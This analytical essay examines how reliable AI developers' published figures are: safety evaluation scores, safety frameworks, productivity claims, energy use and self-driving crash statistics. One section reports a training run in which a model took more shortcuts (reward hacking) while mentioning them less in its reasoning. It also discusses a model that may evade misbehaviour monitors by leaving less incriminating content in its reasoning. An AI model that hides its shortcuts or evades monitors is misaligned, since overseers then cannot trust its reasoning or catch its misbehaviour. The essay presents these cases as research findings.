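GPT-5.1 Instant's score fell almost nine points in five months. OpenAI says it tests the latest version of each older model, so an update could explain some of the fall. New prompts, a new grader or chance could also have contributed. OpenAI says that model versions, prompts and graders all change over time, but it doesn't say which of them changed between any two system cards.

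The cards don't state how many prompts each test contains, but the scores allow a rough estimate. In August, the models scored 90.6%, 92.5% or 94.3% on extremism, which correspond to 48, 49 and 50 correct answers out of 53. If the test has 53 prompts, one answer changes the score by almost two points. The self-harm test must be larger, because two models scored 93.4% and 93.2%, and a gap that small requires more than 330 prompts if both models answered the same ones. With that many prompts, chance would move a score of 90% by about three points either way, so chance probably can't explain the whole fall for GPT-5.1.

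The most striking jump is on hate speech, where GPT-5.5 Instant passed 82.7% of prompts in May and 100% in August. OpenAI had already attributed another GPT-5.5 model's low hate-speech score to translation requests that OpenAI's policies allow. Removing such requests from the test would be a fair correction, but the August card doesn't mention any correction.

Comparisons within a single card are much more reliable than comparisons between cards, because OpenAI reruns the older models. The Border Patrol, by contrast, changed how it counted assaults without recalculating earlier years. Cards can also be linked through a model that appears in both. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 6.6% of self-harm prompts at launch, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant at its launch, but linking the cards through GPT-5.5 Instant removes this apparent decline in safety. GPT-5.5 Instant failed 12.2% in May, and in August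 Sol had 42% as many failures as that model. This puts Sol's failure rate at about 5.2% on the May scale, compared with 6.4% for GPT-5.2, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

The fixed tests score only the last answer in a conversation, while the simulated tests measure the share of all the model's messages that comply. If every simulated conversation had 20 replies and one was dangerous, the model would score 95%, even though every simulated user had received a dangerous reply.

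OpenAI also removed easy items from a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It disclosed the removal in December but had probably made it by November, because the November card has the same scores for two of the models. In the October results, the August version of GPT-5 failed about 5% of jailbreak prompts on average and the October version failed 3%. In the November results, they failed 32% and 15%. The improvement grew from 2 percentage points to 17, mostly because the test had fewer easy prompts. Removing prompts that every model passes multiplies all the failure rates by the same factor, so the percentage fall in the failure rate is a more reliable measure than the gain in points. That fall was about 41% before the change and 53% after.

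The cards sometimes report bad results. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 90.1% of messages on the simulated self-harm test, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. That is a tripling of the failure rate, and OpenAI called the decline statistically significant. It also said it had seen no increase in bad responses during trials with real users, and it released the model. The trials may be better evidence about ordinary users, but OpenAI published no numbers from them. In November 2025 it had warned that such trials are small and the events rare, so the results have wide margins of error. If one group of users receives 10 bad answers and the other 15, for example, the difference could easily be chance.

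### When the indicator improves and the behaviour does not

Some safety figures depend on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a high grade without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses what happened, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

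| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The signs in the model's solutions suggest that it took more shortcuts than before, but anyone who followed only its written reasoning would have reported a large improvement. If those signs rose in proportion to the shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46.

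By these numbers, the count of shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. The amount of wording about them fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model wrote less about each one.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This is still one small run, unconnected to any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The training process rewarded the model for a better-looking indicator, without anyone at Google altering a count or a category, which makes this an unusually pure case of Goodhart's problem. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

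GPT-6 Astra's lower count of misbehaviour flags may also overstate how much its behaviour improved. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depend on that reasoning, part of the drop could come from monitors missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. In a hypothetical case where monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean only 25% less misbehaviour. However, OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Other tests also found Astra better behaved, although such results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested.

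### Before and after safeguards

OpenAI's cards for May and August 2026 state that the Production Benchmarks test a model without the product's wider safeguards. GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable answers to 80.6% of the sexual-content prompts, down from 85.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI said that a separate safeguard prevents graphic erotic content from reaching users, but the card doesn't give its success rate. Users would still get an unacceptable answer to about 2% of these prompts if the safeguard stopped 90% of such answers, and to almost 10% if it stopped half.

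*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safety measures. The first set shows what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work. The paper's July 2025 review found that OpenAI had published both for o1, Anthropic only the first for Claude 3.5, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5.

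To show why both matter, the researchers measured how much potentially dangerous chemistry four models knew and how often they complied with dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

If a developer published only the chemistry scores, o1 and GPT-4o would look equally dangerous. If it published only compliance, o1 would look similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be much more useful to someone who disabled its safeguards. The researchers had no access to versions without safety training, so they used harmless questions as a stand-in, and they call the exercise a proof of concept.

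### What a threshold commits a developer to

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. They set out the rules in safety frameworks, which twelve companies had published by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework specifies a level of capability and the safeguards required at that level. A developer can weaken the framework by raising the level, judging the evidence more leniently or reducing the required safeguards.

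In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that safety frameworks had become more complete but had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades are judgements, but anyone can compare the old and new texts of a framework to check whether its commitments were weakened.

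Anthropic's framework had committed the company to hold back more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

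OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025. Its revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

Both companies gave competition as the reason, and it is a serious one, because the world may be no safer if a cautious developer stops and a reckless one continues. But when a promise depends on what rivals do, the public can be less sure what will happen when a model crosses a threshold. Although both companies announced their changes, someone who remembers only that a developer "has a safety framework" could still miss that the commitment has changed.

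In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about how to interpret a rule that OpenAI had left in place. OpenAI had treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and with it a new California law, by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had intended the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

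OpenAI may have described its original intention correctly, but its defence is weaker because it settled the ambiguity when it already had a model to release. A developer in that position has the same advantage as an agency that chooses a definition after seeing the results. The clarification would have been more convincing if OpenAI had made it before any model reached the threshold.

Thresholds can still have consequences. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a higher level than High, for cybersecurity. The framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet this requirement. A developer interested only in avoiding obligations would have looked for a reason to rate the model lower. But the rating is also good publicity for the model's capabilities, and OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger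 protections.

Other ratings leave more room for judgement. OpenAI defines High biological capability partly by whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice" cause severe harm. In December 2025 it treated GPT-5.2 as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. This was cautious, but because the threshold has no numerical cut-off, a less cautious developer could rate a model with similar results below High, and an outsider would struggle to prove that rating wrong.

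### Scores that outsiders can reproduce

The best evidence in the developers' favour comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compared published scores for eight developers' models with its own runs of GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
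| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison is better at ruling out large exaggeration than small, because Epoch AI's own scores have a standard error of two to three points. A test of a single model would usually miss an inflation of four points. Mistral did not publish a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. That could be chance, or a slight tendency to report the most favourable set-up.

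Developers can do little to shape a GPQA score, because the questions and correct answers already exist and anyone with access to the model can run the test. A developer that added ten points would soon get caught. OpenAI's self-harm scores, however, depend on conversations, policies and a grader that the company controls, and it has good privacy reasons not to release real conversations about suicide. Epoch AI's result shows that developers report accurately when others can easily check their figures, so it isn't evidence that the self-harm scores are accurate.

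Scores on a shared test can be compared only if the method stays fixed. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 47.6% in OpenAI's December card, 55.4% in March and 51.5% in May. In May OpenAI disclosed that it had updated its implementation, and it began adjusting scores for answer length because longer answers tend to earn more points. It published both adjusted and unadjusted scores and recalculated those of older models, so readers could see how the adjustment changed the results.

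Reproducing a score also cannot show whether the questions were in the model's training data. If they were, the developer and Epoch AI would get the same inflated result. Their agreement is good evidence that developers reported their GPQA scores honestly, but much weaker evidence of how well the models would handle new scientific problems.

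## Can developers' figures on productivity and energy be trusted?

Epoch AI could check developers' science scores by running the same questions again. Time saved is harder to check because nobody observes how long the job would have taken without AI. Researchers can ask users or an AI model to guess that time, or they can run a trial that randomly assigns who gets the AI.

### Three ways to measure an hour saved

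Users' own estimates of the time AI saves them tend to be large. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week. But a scientist might use AI to make a chart that would have taken three hours by hand, and that they would otherwise have done without. They could honestly report saving three hours, although their working week is no shorter.

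The scientists' other answers suggest that not all the saved time turns into finished research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Reporting this is to the study's credit, since Google sells AI to scientists. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a similar gap when it surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

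Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) instead used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut this by about 80%, to 18 minutes. METR (2026) defined time savings in the same way for coding sessions, dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with it. By this measure, Anthropic's result is a fivefold speedup.

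Anthropic estimates how long a task takes both with and without Claude, but a conversation contains little evidence of what the user did next. If a 90-minute job takes 18 minutes with Claude, and the user then spends half an hour checking and fixing the answer, the saving falls from 80% to 47%. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at, so the average saving is weak evidence of how much time it would save on the rest of their work.

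Anthropic extrapolated from these tasks to the whole US economy and estimated an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. TIME advised readers to take such numbers "with a large pinch of salt" because the method is unorthodox. According to gend.co's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, Anthropic later cut the figure to about 1.0 points to account for the tasks at which Claude fails. Over a decade, the original figure would make the economy about 20% more productive, compared with about 10% for the revised one. Anyone who quotes only the original figure leaves out Anthropic's own correction.

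Anthropic has since run a randomised trial, reported in its *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), which produced a much more modest result. The company recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code with little supervision. It gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to its own agent, Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

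Six months is short for social science, and some of those projects may still become papers. The trial also compares somewhat more AI use with somewhat less, because the control group used AI too. For data analysis, 35% of the control group used it, compared with 42% of the people with free access.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had chosen to use coding agents, and they produced more research than people who hadn't. But early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, and the trial, which removes this difference, found no extra papers. Anthropic could have published only the favorable comparison, but it also published the trial's result, which was unfavorable to its own product. This is good evidence that it did not shape that result.

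### The programmers who felt faster

The best-known independent trial studied programmers, though its results are now dated. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) recounts how METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

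The slowdown had a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%, and applied to experts working on code they already knew well. It is not a reliable figure for the tools of late 2026. The gap between perceived and measured speed is more likely to last, since better models don't obviously make people better at estimating how long a job would have taken without them. That gap is a good reason to doubt the level of any survey figure, including the scientists' seven hours, but it doesn't justify subtracting 39 points from it.

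METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and abandoned its design six months later. METR (2026) explained that many developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer held back every task that AI speeds up, the trial would show no saving.

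| Group in METR's follow-up | Estimated change in task time | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Some readers took the first row to mean that AI now makes programmers 18% more productive. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) correctly notes that METR never concluded this, and METR called the data an unreliable signal. METR also had trouble timing people who run several agents at once, because their hours on different tasks overlap.

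In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Models have advanced a great deal since then. As the tools become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them, which makes a reliable trial of professional programmers harder to run.

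Public records of finished work avoid this problem, although they can't isolate the effect of AI as well as a trial can. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) draws on a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who followed software through the stages of production. They found that AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases, the finished versions that users receive. The same article cites a check of economics papers posted online, which found no surge in their number. Some of the benefit may be in quality or may come later, but the increase in code is not a reliable measure of the increase in finished software.

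### How much of a developer's own work does its AI do?

AI developers are also heavy users of their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside companies. That is true, so outsiders depend on the companies' own figures, which are easy to confuse.

| What the figure measures | Example | What it can't show |
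|---|---|---|
| Code | Anthropic staff merged 8 times as much a day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024 | Whether the extra code was worth writing |
| Activity | OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day | Whether the agents achieved anything |
| Tasks completed | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | How they would do on work nobody gave them |
| Share of work led | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | How much faster the whole went |
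| Gain in output | Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before | How much of the gain AI caused |

AI can write 90% of the code without making engineers ten times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the true gain would be less than twofold, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. For example, an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 80, while AI adds 720 lines of dashboards and minor tools. AI would then be writing 90% of the code, and the total would be eight times as large, but its value would have risen only if the 720 lines were worth more than the 20 that the engineer no longer writes.

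Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would only double the number of projects the researcher could complete and the amount of code they needed. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers have found ways to use extra code in place of other work, or that the extra lines are worth less than the old ones.

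Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but this depends mostly on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. A reader of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong replied that their own team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa acknowledged that colleagues at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no person other than Kwa had.

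Outsiders can examine some of the code themselves. OpenAI keeps the code for Codex, its coding agent, in a public repository, and Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The estimates are better than line counts because a long but trivial change should score low. But they measure only the effort the work would have taken, which doesn't show whether the work was useful.

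Success rates are a closer measure of useful output. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". The complaint is fair, though OpenAI published its definition, so readers can see how demanding it is. The report also acknowledged that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help.

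OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both increases could come partly from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of the work on inference code, which serves models to users. If a team gave its agents only those two kinds of work and raised the share of tasks that were checks from 10% to 40%, its overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

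The September success rates also left out tasks whose outcome OpenAI's classifier could not determine. If the November figures do the same and 30% of outcomes were unclear, a 46% success rate would mean about 32 known successes in every 100 tasks. The true rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the unclear tasks succeeded.

OpenAI voluntarily published the 25% and its researchers' complaints about agents' poor judgement and "AI slop", which shows that self-reported results can include bad news. But this bad news was fairly easy to disclose. A company asking the public to trust it with automated research may be glad to show that people still do the hard parts, and it can present a low score now as room for growth.

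Developers have reasons to show investors a high figure and regulators a low one, so readers can't correct for bias by assuming that every figure is too high. Anthropic may have had an incentive to report a low figure in its August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two seemed plausible.

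METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible but left out the doubt. The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

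Staff surveys have not established how much AI raises productivity at the companies developing it. METR (2026) judged a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even an accurate survey would not show how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with a new model, Mythos, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about a fortyfold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about fivefold. By that estimate, the reported gain is nearly enough to double progress, and so is much less reassuring than Anthropic's estimate implies.

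METR measured progress more directly, with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks, and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

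METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This is the best available estimate of the gain in output, because outsiders made it and it concerns results. But it covers only well-specified tasks, where benchmarks work best, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

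### What 0.24 watt-hours covers

Google's energy figure is better supported than any of these, because electricity use can be metered. Besides the 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt, Google reported 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. According to *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Google measured the energy in its working data centres but calculated emissions and water from company-wide averages. All three figures depend on what Google chose to include.

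| Choice | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | The middle text prompt | The extra energy of the heaviest prompts; images and video |
| System boundary | AI chips, the computers that host them, idle machines, data centre overhead | Training the models |
| Carbon accounting | Emissions after crediting Google's clean-energy purchases; making the hardware | Emissions of the local grids that supply the power |
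| Water | Cooling at data centres | Water that power stations use |

Google deserves credit for including more than the AI chips in its estimate of Gemini's energy use, since counting only the chips would have given a smaller number. According to RCR Wireless' *What's the environmental cost of that Gemini prompt?*, the estimate also covers the host computers' processors and memory, and machines that stand idle so that Gemini can respond quickly. Leaving out training is reasonable when estimating the energy that one more prompt uses, but not when estimating the footprint of Gemini as a whole.

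Google says it uses the median because it reflects typical behaviour, according to Particle.news. That is a good reason if a user wants to know how much energy an ordinary question uses. But AI Singapore's *Is Google's Reveal of Gemini's Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) objects that the median hides complex requests, that Google never described the median prompt's length, and that it gave no totals. The lack of totals is the most serious of these problems, because readers can't calculate total energy by multiplying a median by the number of prompts, as they could with an average. CBS News presented Google's figure alongside Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT, but Altman's is an average, so the two don't show which product uses less energy.

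Google also said that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. A median can fall sharply without any gain in efficiency. Suppose 60% of prompts use 8 watt-hours and 40% use 0.3, and a year later the shares have swapped. The median drops from 8 to 0.3, a 27-fold fall, but the average drops by only 31%. Google credits better models, software and chips, which surely helped, but outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from efficiency without knowing the average.

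Critics object more strongly to the carbon figure. *In a first, Google has released data* explains that Google used a market-based estimate, which counts the clean electricity a company pays for, rather than the average of the grids where it operates. The argument for this method is that it rewards companies for financing clean power, but a data centre whose owner pays for clean power may still run on gas at night. Google's numbers imply at most 125 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. On a grid that emits 350 grams, close to the US average, the electricity for the same prompt would emit 0.084 grams, nearly three times Google's figure.

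Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold while the carbon footprint fell 44-fold. Emissions per watt-hour must therefore have fallen by a quarter. Under market-based accounting, a new contract for wind power can produce such a fall without changing what the local power stations burn.

The figure of five drops of water is the least useful of the three. TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* reports the objection that most of AI's water use is indirect, at the power stations that supply the electricity. Google's label was accurate for on-site water, but many readers will have assumed the figure covered all water use.

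The figure of 0.24 watt-hours is therefore believable for an ordinary text prompt in 2025, but it can't show that AI's total energy use is small or falling. Google's emissions grew by 11% in 2024 on the measure the company uses for its climate target.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In late 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous sources connected with OpenAI who alleged that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. They said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to people familiar with the matter, his parting message described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm.

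Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its research, and it maintained that its economists still published rigorous work.

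Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it doesn't address the allegation. If a study of job losses has to wait until OpenAI can offer a remedy, readers will see the benefits first. Hiring a chief economist doesn't address it either, because the dispute was about what the team was allowed to release.

The evidence for the allegation is moderate. Four sources agreed, and Cunningham gave up a research job over the issue, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. But Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, and people who leave over a disagreement usually describe it from their own side. Cunningham then joined METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. METR had published its trial of programmers two months before Cunningham left OpenAI, so the dispute did not influence that result.

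OpenAI's later reports on its own research include weak results, but these concern how well its agents work, not whose jobs the agents might replace, so they can't show whether the economists' complaint was justified. A list of the economic studies OpenAI had started, with the date of each and what happened to it, would be much better evidence. Medical researchers already register trials in advance so that others can notice when a result never appears.

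## What do crash figures for self-driving cars show?

A car crash usually leaves records outside the company, which an unpublished study may not. Police write reports, insurers pay claims, hospitals treat the injured, and US regulators require companies to report many crashes that involve automated driving. Outsiders can therefore check the safety of self-driving cars better than that of any other AI product, though how much they can check depends on the company. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the list of crashes behind its figures, while the carmaker Tesla mostly publishes totals.

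### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required these reports since 2021. Its current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), separate automated driving systems, which do all the driving, from driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human stays responsible. For either type, a company must report a crash within five days if two conditions are both met. The software was engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash, and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Companies with automated driving systems must also report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and many that only damage property.

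A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a cap of about $139 million. It can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the written account of what happened, which is usually the item a reader most wants.

### How Waymo and Tesla build their figures

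Tesla's main product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system despite its name. Tesla also runs a small fleet of robotaxis.

| | Waymo | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | No driver in the car | A driver who must supervise |
| Distance | 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Over 8 billion miles by early 2026 |
| Roads | City streets | All roads; 58% of recent miles on highways |
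| Crashes in the headline figure | Those with an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment | Those that set off the Tesla's own airbags or similar restraints |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes on similar streets in the same areas | Tow-away crashes across the US |
| Latest claim | 82% fewer airbag crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries | 9 times fewer major collisions |
| Underlying data | Crash list, miles and baseline, all downloadable | Not published |

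The human baseline depends heavily on the area chosen. On its safety web page, Waymo puts human drivers' injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the San Francisco baseline but would be 66% below the Phoenix one.

### Is a Tesla on FSD nine times safer?

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, reports that the "9 times" figure comes from Tesla's marketing in November 2026. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data* reproduces the figures for the year to February 2026, which show how Tesla gets such a number.

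| Who is driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD, with a supervising driver | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 0.86 million |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 0.66 million |

Dividing the first row by the last gives eight, but the two rows cover different kinds of crashes. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla counts its own crashes only if airbags deploy, while its US average counts crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are milder. The federal database Tesla used also records whether airbags deployed. A former NHTSA statistician recalculated an earlier claim of "10 times" using only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the US average, and got about three. The same correction would reduce eight to between two and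 three.

Even the corrected figure compares cars about four years old with a national fleet that averages almost 13, and newer cars of every make crash less. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called Tesla's report "marketing puffery" (Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*).

Tesla defends the tow-away data as the federal source closest in severity to its own major collisions, and concedes that its assumptions could make the US average too high or too low. That doesn't explain why it left out the airbag field, and Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions. The correction may be too harsh, though. It implies that the average American car goes roughly 2 million miles between airbag crashes, which would make a fairly new Tesla with active safety features barely better than average when driven manually. That is odd, and one reason could be that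 police never hear of some airbag crashes, whereas Teslas report theirs automatically.

Tesla's comparison with its own manually driven cars is stronger, because it removes most of the differences in age and make. In that comparison, cars using FSD travel 2.4 times as far between major collisions. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road, so the mix of highways and city streets can't fully explain the difference. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and research on driver assistance finds that they often avoid it in complicated traffic. The hardest miles may therefore be counted as manual driving.

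Some FSD crashes may also be counted as manual driving. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active in the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. aggregoctt's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* quotes Tesla's reasoning that five seconds is enough to catch cases where the driver takes over just before impact. But if a driver takes over ten seconds before, the crash counts as manual, which lowers the FSD total and raises the manual one. Suppose FSD had 100 crashes and manual driving had 240 over the same distance. Moving 20 crashes back to FSD would leave manual driving with about 1.8 times as many crashes as FSD, down from 2.4.

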